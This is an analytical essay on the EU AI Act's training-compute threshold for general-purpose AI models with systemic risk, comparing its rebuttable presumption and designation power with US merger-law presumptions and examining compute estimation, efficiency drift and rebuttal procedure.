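# Rebuttable presumptions and designation powers as triggers for AI safeguards

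## Bright lines, presumptions and designation powers

A hybrid trigger imposes legal duties using a measurable line and a power to depart from that line case by case. The European Union's AI Act contains one for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. If a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25, the Act presumes from that figure alone that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, equates these with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities counts as one "with systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. Systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, and its effects on the EU's market or society can spread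 at scale.

The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but can submit arguments with its notification to show that this particular model poses no systemic risk (EY, 2025). The Commission then decides whether to accept them. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

The Act combines a bright line, a rebuttable presumption and a designation power. Anyone with the training records can apply the bright line without judging risk. Regulators in the EU and the United States have used some or all of these tools on merging companies, digital platforms and large financial firms. How drafters combine the tools affects how predictable the results are, how often they are wrong and how much room they leave for political pressure.

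### Rules and standards

Lawyers debated this choice long before it arose for AI. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how lawmakers should frame legal commands, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h", before people act. With a standard, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed", an official or a judge decides what it requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

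Rules typically cost more to create than standards, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each person has to guess how an official will read them and each adjudicator has to work out the answer again. Which is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases. In an invented example, a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. At ten cases, the standard costs 50 in total and the rule 110. The totals are equal at thirty cases, and at a thousand the standard costs 4,010 and the rule 1,100.

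Every developer who considers whether a safety law will cover a planned model is applying that law, and most of them will find that the model isn't covered. Counting only the developers who train a model large enough for the extra duties, who may be few, therefore understates how often the law is applied and makes the case for a standard look stronger than it is. Kaplow's other main consideration also favors a rule, because people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are planning. A developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't know what an official will later think of the finished model.

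Critics usually complain that bright lines catch cases that do not warrant the duties (false positives) and miss cases that do (false negatives). Kaplow separates this problem from timing. A law can be simple or complex whether its content is set early or late, so even a rule written in advance can be very detailed. In principle, a legislature could write a long formula that combined compute, test scores and numbers of users. But it would have to know beforehand how those factors combine to create danger, which is hard for a technology whose abilities often become clear only in use.

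Under a hybrid trigger, the simple rule decides most cases, and officials apply a standard only when somebody contests the result. With the same invented figures, a thousand cases with twenty disputes would cost 1,190: 1,100 for the rule, 10 to write the standard and 80 to apply it. If half the cases were disputed, the total would rise to 3,110 and most of the saving would disappear. The value of a hybrid trigger therefore depends a good deal on how hard it is to object, which the law determines through the burdens of proof.

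### The anatomy of a presumption

A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from one proven fact and stands unless the affected party disproves it. In the developer's case, the proven fact is the amount of training compute, and the conclusion is that the model has high-impact capabilities. This is presumed because models trained with that much compute tend to be among the most capable, but a particular model may not be.

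A presumption may shift either one or two burdens to the affected party. It may shift only the burden of producing evidence, which is the duty to offer enough evidence to put the point in dispute. Or it may also shift the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker. The party carrying that burden loses if the evidence is balanced. Suppose the decision-maker still can't tell, after all the tests and expert reports, whether the model is dangerous. The duties then stay if the developer carries the burden of persuasion and fall away if the regulator does, even though the line, the evidence and the model are the same.

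### The merger presumption in US law

American merger law has used a presumption of this kind for more than sixty years. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", a standard in Kaplow's sense that requires judges to predict how a market will develop. The U.S. Supreme Court added a presumption to this standard in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The proposed merger of two Philadelphia banks would have given them at least 30% of commercial banking in a four-county area and raised the share of the two largest banks there from 44% to 59%. The Court held that a merger that produces a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration is unlawful unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that it is not likely to harm competition.

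The justices gave practical reasons. Economic data on markets are "complex and elusive", long inquiries can defeat the statute's purpose, and companies cannot plan unless they can assess the legal consequences of a merger with some confidence. The Court gave little weight to the rebuttal from bank officers, who testified that competition would stay vigorous but gave no concrete reasons. It was also not persuaded by the argument that unhappy customers could turn to forty other banks.

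Today's line comes from the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines as the sum of the squares of the market shares. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000; many small firms give a number near zero. The law firm summary in Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ* sets out two ways to trigger the presumption of illegality:

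- the HHI after the merger is above 1,800 and the merger raised it by more than 100, or
- the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the merger raised the HHI by more than 100.

In an invented market, firms A to F hold shares of 30, 25, 20, 15, 8 and 2 percent. The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 64 + 4 = 2,218. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab.

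| Merger | Combined share | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 23% | 2 × 15 × 8 = 240 | 2,458 | Yes |
| A and F | 32% | 2 × 30 × 2 = 120 | 2,338 | Yes, on both tests |
| B and F | 27% | 2 × 25 × 2 = 100 | 2,318 | No, the rise is not above 100 |

B and F get this result because their merger falls just short of the line, not because anyone has judged it harmless. A company's lawyers can establish in an afternoon that a merger falls short once everyone agrees on what the market is, but in practice people often disagree about that.

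The agencies also change the threshold. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the 1,800 and 100 figures applied from 1982 to 2010, and the guidelines that followed presumed harm only above 2,500 with a rise of more than 200. The merger of D and E, at 2,458, would not have triggered the presumption in 2015 but does now. The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies jointly decided to keep the present version at the start of the second Trump administration, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated it as current in the third quarter of 2026. The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges do cite them, and Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that they did so most prominently for the presumption based on market structure.

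### What it takes to rebut

A merger can far exceed the market concentration threshold that makes it presumptively illegal and still go through. In *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc* (1990), a case about underground drilling rigs, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the government even though it had established the presumption. Tamrock, with an average 40.8% of US sales, was buying Secoma, with 17.5%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, rose from 2,878 to 4,303.

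The buyer and seller challenged the statistics. Customers had bought 22 of these rigs in the United States in 1986, 43 in 1987 and 38 in 1988, so each sale moved the seller's market share by two to five points, and one large order could move a firm from last place to first. Secoma had sold none in 1983 or 1984 but led the market by 1989. The companies also pointed out that customers spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a rig and typically insisted on several confidential bids, and that two competitors had entered the market in 1989.

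The government argued that the companies had to show clearly that new entry would be "quick and effective". Judge Clarence Thomas, writing for the court, rejected that standard. Under his framework, the government establishes the presumption by proving concentration, and the burden of producing evidence then shifts to the companies. If they meet it, the government must produce more evidence, and it bears the burden of persuasion "at all times". Requiring a company to disprove harm "clearly" would in effect shift the burden of persuasion to the company, and the government could gain that advantage merely by filing market shares. The government lost because it had produced no further evidence. The courts of appeals for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits later adopted the same framework, according to *Demonstrating Absence of Anticompetitive Effects*.

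This is in tension with the 1963 decision. The Supreme Court has never withdrawn the word "clearly", but the D.C. Circuit read later cases, beginning with *General Dynamics* in 1974, as having made the presumption easier to rebut. In that case two leading coal producers had large market shares, but one owned only minimal reserves, already promised to customers, so its past sales were a poor guide to its future strength. The antitrust scholars Hovenkamp and Shapiro sort the usual rebuttals into three kinds: that the market is badly defined or the shares exaggerate the danger, that new competitors will keep prices down, and that the merger brings efficiencies large enough to offset the harm.

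Rebutting the presumption takes more evidence the further a case is above the threshold. The D.C. Circuit held that companies must bring more evidence when the government's opening case is more compelling, and the 2023 guidelines adopt a similar sliding scale. This seems sensible, since a generalisation is more likely to fail near the threshold than far above it. But it makes the rule somewhat less predictable, because a firm can calculate whether the presumption applies to it but not how much evidence would rebut it.

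The AI Act appears to be stricter with the affected party. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes guidelines that let developers contest the classification if they "demonstrate", from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. On a natural reading, the developer bears the burden of persuasion, and the duties remain in place if the evidence is evenly balanced.

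### Four jobs for a number

Presumptions are only one use for a threshold. A number in a law can do any of these jobs:

- It can settle the matter, as a voting age of 18 does, since no official asks how mature a particular voter is.
- It can create a rebuttable presumption, as the AI Act's compute line and the size thresholds for "gatekeeper" platforms in the EU's Digital Markets Act do.
- It can select cases for closer study, which is how the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US financial regulators, has used measures of size to find firms worth examining.
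- It can serve as a necessary minimum, like the rise of more than 100 HHI points without which neither merger presumption applies.

A threshold's legal effect can change while its number stays the same. Minneapolis Fed's *A Widget Example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* describes older merger guidelines in which a rise of more than 50 points in a market above 1,800 only raised "red flags"; today 1,800 forms part of a presumption of illegality. The role of the 30% market share has also changed. In 1963 the Supreme Court expressly declined to name the smallest share that would be too much, saying only that 30% was, and sixty years later the antitrust agencies made 30% a threshold.

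The label in a statute doesn't determine how a numerical threshold works in practice. If no one ever rebuts a presumption, the threshold effectively decides the outcome. If any plausible objection defeats it, the threshold does little more than select cases for study. The D.C. Circuit came close to that view when it called market concentration "a convenient starting point for a broader inquiry".

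### Release from above, capture from below

Rebuttal corrects only false positives, by releasing firms or models that are above the threshold but should not be covered. To correct false negatives, the law also needs a way to cover firms or models below the threshold. In a hybrid trigger this is usually a designation power, which lets the regulator place a named firm, service or model under extra duties by its own decision.

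Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, a model can enter the systemic-risk class either by having high-impact capabilities or by designation. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. It applies a list of criteria rather than a single measurement. EY also notes that the Commission can designate a model presenting systemic risk that nobody has notified it about, so the power is useful when a notification is missing as well as when a threshold is badly set.

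Under US merger law, the government can challenge a merger that falls below the threshold for a presumption without any designation, but it must then prove the likely harm with other evidence. Courts in the 1960s made that harm easy to prove. In *Von's Grocery* (1966), the Supreme Court ordered the parties to undo a merger that had created a grocery chain with 7.5% of sales in Los Angeles, citing the trend towards concentration. After that, companies could hardly treat any particular market share as safe.

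Wrongly covering a model is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out. A developer whose model is wrongly caught above the line knows it, has the test results and has a strong reason to object. When a dangerous model falls below the line, its developer has no such reason, so the regulator must first notice the model and then build a case with information that the company mostly holds. Left to itself, a hybrid trigger will probably correct more false positives than false negatives, even if the statute provides for correcting both.

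Release and capture also affect predictability differently. Release leaves the line intact for developers below it, and those above it at least know that the duties apply by default. Under capture, developers can no longer be sure that staying below the line keeps them free of the duties, although clear designation criteria can restore some of that assurance. Both powers also invite lobbying by individual companies and their rivals, because an official can make decisions about a named company. With a pure bright line, such pressure is mostly limited to when legislators choose the number.

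## Training compute as the EU's bright line

The AI Act's legal test concerns what a model can do, and the Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute as a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, also allows high-impact capabilities to be shown with suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

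A model below the line could therefore also meet the legal test if it matched the leading models, and its developer would then owe the extra duties without any Commission decision. But the Commission might never hear of it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer currently has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the compute line or when it heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act.

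The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep them in step with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It would do this through delegated acts, which are binding measures that amend details of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects. In July 2026 the compute threshold was still at its original value.

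### Why compute

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in a model (the numerical values that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of data used to train it. Lawmakers could therefore set one threshold for compute instead of separate ones for model size and data.

The other attraction of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training. According to the Act's preamble, they can tell beforehand whether a model will cross the line because they reserve chips for a large training run well in advance. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they got it. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total during and after training. Developers can't assess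 capabilities this early because, according to the preamble as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only after it is on the market.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest early case for compute. It cited "scaling laws", the regularities by which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute is expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. One Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s,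 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute to serve only as a first filter, which regulators would use to learn which models exist and to make companies investigate the risks. Compute alone could trigger some precautions, provided that developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The final choice of safeguards should depend on tests of the model itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ranked the options similarly in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They called compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" that is easy to measure early. They thought that capabilities track risk better, and that direct estimates of risk would be best in theory but are too unreliable to act on.

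The AI Act uses the compute threshold as more than a filter. A developer whose model exceeds it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. Heim and Koessler still thought the Act was mostly consistent with their advice. That seems fair for risk reduction, because what a developer has to do depends on what its evaluations find, but the duties themselves start as soon as the model crosses the threshold.

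Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler's paper, from the same year, was in part a reply. The European Commission took a position between the two in 2025, when it explained the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP that it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It called compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one "at present", and said it would keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply easily.

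### What goes into the total

AI companies use compute for failed experiments, safety tests and several different models, so the Commission had to decide which compute to attribute to each model. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run (pre-training) | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses |
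| Fine-tuning and other later training | Exploratory research that only taught the staff something |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing model whose weights (learned parameters) went into the new one | Training a parent model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers |

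The compute used to generate rejected samples counts because the selection depended on them. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute used in failed data-generation experiments doesn't count if the developer throws the results away.

Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling-law research related performance to pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also thought it impractical to re-measure a model every time someone fine-tuned it. But the Act's preamble had already listed fine-tuning and synthetic data among the activities that count.

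### Estimating it

The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the run achieves. For one of its sample models, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. On those figures, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

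The second method starts from the model's design. For large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to see how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, which makes two plus four.

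Huawei reported that Pangu Ultra, a language model it described in 2025, has 135 billion parameters and trained on 13.2 trillion tokens:

6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.07 × 10^25

This is just above the line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, lists Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B in the same year and reported 36 trillion training tokens. It has 235 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the model, here about 22 billion parameters. The smaller number belongs in the formula:

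6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24

The model's training compute is a little under half the EU threshold. Counting all 235 billion parameters would incorrectly put it at 5.1 × 10^25, about five times the threshold. Both figures cover only pre-training, and later training would add to them.

Pangu Ultra also shows how the 30% margin blurs the bright line. A developer that reported 1.07 × 10^25 could have used as little as 7.5 × 10^24, and any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of the line. Heim and Koessler thought that such details hardly mattered while the compute of large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth. They are right for most developers, but a company that plans a model just under the line has more reason to worry, because the law applies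 to the true total.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often take somebody else's model and train it further. The Commission doesn't want every such company to inherit the original developer's duties, so it has set an indicative test. Under this test, a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too.

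The test is relative because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company can add up to 10^25 FLOP before it takes on the duties. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For any model above the 10^25 line, this substitute is stricter than a third of the model's actual training compute. In this example, the company would reach the limit with a third as much added compute, only because the original developer had kept its training compute secret.

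The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule also appears to leave a gap just under the main line. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is only 22% of the original. The second company wouldn't normally count as a provider, and the first isn't responsible for the second company's training. The Commission could still treat such a case differently, since it calls the test indicative and promises to look at individual circumstances.

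The rule also assumes that a large change in a model takes a lot of compute. A short round of training aimed at one dangerous skill could matter more than a long round on general text and would stay well under the one-third threshold.

### How the line drifts from capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 / g^t FLOP after t years.

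| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years at the sixfold rate, a developer would need less than half of 10^23 FLOP to reproduce the capabilities that the line first marked. The Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knows with much precision how fast training is becoming more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the gain at the top of that range is about 25 times the gain at the bottom. Dario Amodei, the chief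 executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Neither figure is recent enough to be a good guide to the training methods of 2026.

The Act's definition complicates the case for lowering the threshold, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the European Commission reads this as a level that rises over time. When all developers become more efficient, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP improves, but so do the leading models, so the gap between them depends mainly on how much more compute the leading models use. That amount has grown quickly, from an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 in early 2025, about 22 times as much, according to Epoch AI. A new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore unlikely to be among the most advanced, and the presumption will be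 wrong about such models more and more often.

So if the aim is to cover the leading models, a fixed threshold produces more and more false positives. If the aim is to cover every model that can do what worried lawmakers in 2023, it produces more and more false negatives, because a model is no less able to help with a cyberattack after a better one appears. Heim and Koessler listed efficiency gains as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise it were evidence that the models it catches are fairly harmless and the growing number of smaller companies that can afford to cross it. Society's defences against misuse matter too.

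### Distillation, reasoning and post-training

Efficiency gains shift the whole relation between compute and capability. Three techniques also make models with the same counted compute differ from one another.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger parent. In a hypothetical case, the parent has 500 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It then writes a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this step takes 10^24 FLOP. The small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the text generation but not the parent's training, so the small model's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model may well be weaker than its parent, but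 part of its ability comes from a training run that used about five times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when allowed to write more. This extra computation happens when somebody uses the model, so it adds nothing to training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores. It also judged that the smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

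Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that it can improve capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They also said that fine-tuning typically uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The official count includes that compute, so a model pre-trained on 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be counted at 2.02 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could perform like a model trained on 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP without post-training.

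The count includes post-training, so a large post-training run can push a model over the line. A model pre-trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP crosses it if the developer then spends 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The total doesn't reset with each release, because the Commission treats everything the same developer does after pre-training as part of one model's lifecycle. A product could therefore cross the line two years after launch through a series of modest updates.

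Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models from their test scores alone and compared the estimates with the known figures. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which would put it over the EU's line. Llama 3 405B's scores suggested 2.6 × 10^25, less than the 3.8 × 10^25 Meta had used. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a single gap of this size may be noise. But the average error suggests that compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when their totals are within a factor of two.

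### How many models are above the line

The most detailed public count is also from Epoch AI. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, with entries up to about mid-2025, and graded its confidence in each one. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

| Confidence | Models | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Published parameters and data, or known hardware and training time |
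| Low precision | 14 | Test scores, reported costs or partial hardware details |
| Speculative | 10 | The company's resources and comparison with its other models |

Only nine of the 33 entries therefore rest on fairly solid evidence. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the speculative entries, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Inflection-2 is the only model for which it cites a total that the developer announced. That total, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, meets Epoch AI's criterion of "at least" 10^25 but may not meet the Act's, which is "greater than" 10^25. The list includes the video models Sora and Veo because they outperformed a Meta model that had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because their developers had plenty of chips.

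The Commission should know more, because developers have had to notify it since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that its AI Office has received information from developers and discussed compliance with them, but gives no number of models. An official count would differ from Epoch AI's because Epoch AI includes models not released in the EU, and because companies that had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

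The number of models above the threshold has probably grown a good deal since mid-2025. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A threshold that covers 300 models can hardly pick out only the most advanced, though how much that matters depends on how easily developers of the other models can rebut the presumption.

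### Alternatives from the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work on these problems. It published their six studies in October 2025 and said the work had informed the July guidelines. The studies don't necessarily represent the Commission's position.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Heim, proposes keeping compute as the trigger but maintaining the threshold better. It examines both methods of estimating compute, the difficulty of applying them to complex model designs and the need for a standard procedure. It proposes that the duty to notify should arise when a company commits resources to pre-training, and that the rules should clarify how certain a company must be that it will exceed the threshold.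 It also recommends that regulators and expert groups review the threshold at regular intervals, which would leave less room for delay than Article 51, under which the Commission acts "when necessary".

Another study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), would measure the legal test directly, using a varied set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so much of the information in their scores is redundant. Principal components analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. This gives each model one or a few general capability scores, which regulators can use to see which models are near the top. Such a score would reflect what a distilled or heavily post-trained model can do,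 however little compute went into it.

In the same collection, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes deciding whether a model is general-purpose by testing abilities such as comprehension and logical reasoning and combining the results into one measure of generality. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose assessing how far a model's behaviour has changed, rather than how much compute went into changing it, as the one-third rule does. That could catch short, targeted modifications that the compute rule misses. Vanschoren (2025) discusses safety tests in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, and a sixth study considers a model's reach, which could matter for a widely used model that is well behind the frontier.

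Capability scores have drawbacks that compute doesn't. Somebody has to choose the benchmarks, run them under comparable conditions and replace them when the best models all score near the maximum. A developer can also train for the tests, or deliberately do badly on them if a high score brings extra duties. Heim and Koessler concluded that a first filter has to be easy to measure early on, which ruled out capability tests. They suggested using compute to identify models and then testing those models to sort them. Forecasting test scores before training partly solves the timing problem, and the Commission already accepts such forecasts from developers who contest the presumption. But under a definition tied to the most advanced models, a developer would have to forecast its rivals' scores as well as its own.

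## How a developer can rebut the presumption under the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers rebuttal in three short paragraphs. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the European Commission and may include arguments that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the model keeps that classification. Most of the practical detail comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

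### From notice to decision

The two-week period for notification starts when the model meets the threshold or when the developer knows that it will, whichever comes first. The European Commission reads this broadly, so a developer may have to notify as soon as it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. For a planned training run, that usually means before training. Recital 112 of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that early notice lets the AI Office anticipate such models and start talking to their developers. This matters most for open-source models, because it may be harder to make a model comply once it is public.

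The developer may present its arguments "with its notification", so it may have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. Article 52 mentions no later opportunity, and its only reassessment procedure is for models that the Commission has designated. A developer whose model was at the frontier when it notified but has since fallen well behind therefore has no express right to request reassessment, although nothing in the Article stops the Commission from reconsidering.

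Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the Commission's file. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

### Duties during the review

Filing arguments doesn't suspend the extra duties. According to the European Commission, the duties start when the model meets the legal condition for high-impact capabilities, which the Commission's *General FAQ* equates with crossing the compute threshold. They end only when the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments.

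Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at constant speed and notifies the Commission 20 days before the start. The model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 50 of the run, so the Commission has 70 days to decide before the extra duties apply. If the Commission takes 200 days, the company must meet those duties for 130 days, even if its rebuttal was correct.

This removes any reason to file weak arguments just to gain time. It also makes good arguments less valuable, because a model may stay competitive for only a year or two and the developer can't recover what it has spent on evaluations. A rebuttal is most valuable to a developer that expects a quick decision or a long product life.

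After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the developer learns that the information it submitted was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model later under the Act's separate criteria.

### What the developer has to prove

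Under Article 52(2), the developer must present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Each of these phrases could make the presumption harder to rebut.

The word "exceptionally" may be a prediction that few developers will succeed or an extra requirement for those who try. The Commission seems to read it as a prediction. It says in its guidelines that models above the threshold typically present systemic risks but that there may be cases where they don't. This reading is more sensible, since a developer's evidence is no weaker because others have already succeeded. But the prediction will become less accurate as more models pass the threshold. If 200 models are above it and only 20 of them are among the most advanced, the developers of most of the 200 should be able to rebut the presumption.

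The phrase "due to its specific characteristics" means that the developer's argument must be about the particular model. A developer can't rebut the presumption by showing that compute is a poor proxy for risk, because that would apply to every model above the compute threshold. A model's design, training data and abilities clearly count as characteristics. It is less clear whether having few users counts, since that is a fact about the market and can change within weeks of launch.

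The European Commission considers arguments against the presumption of high-impact capabilities "sufficiently substantiated" if they are "manifestly calling into question" that presumption. This test isn't in Article 52, though the Digital Markets Act has similar wording. The test is ambiguous because calling a presumption into question takes less than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious. A developer with a slightly better case might therefore still lose a close technical dispute about test methods.

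The developer very probably bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of producing evidence, which is all that the merging companies bore in *Baker Hughes*. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. A developer with evenly balanced evidence has not demonstrated this, and the Commission doesn't have to prove the opposite. The guidelines give the developer the burden of "adducing evidence", which taken alone could mean only the burden of producing it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, also puts the burden of rebuttal on the developer. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that includes the burden of persuasion.

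### A mismatch between two articles

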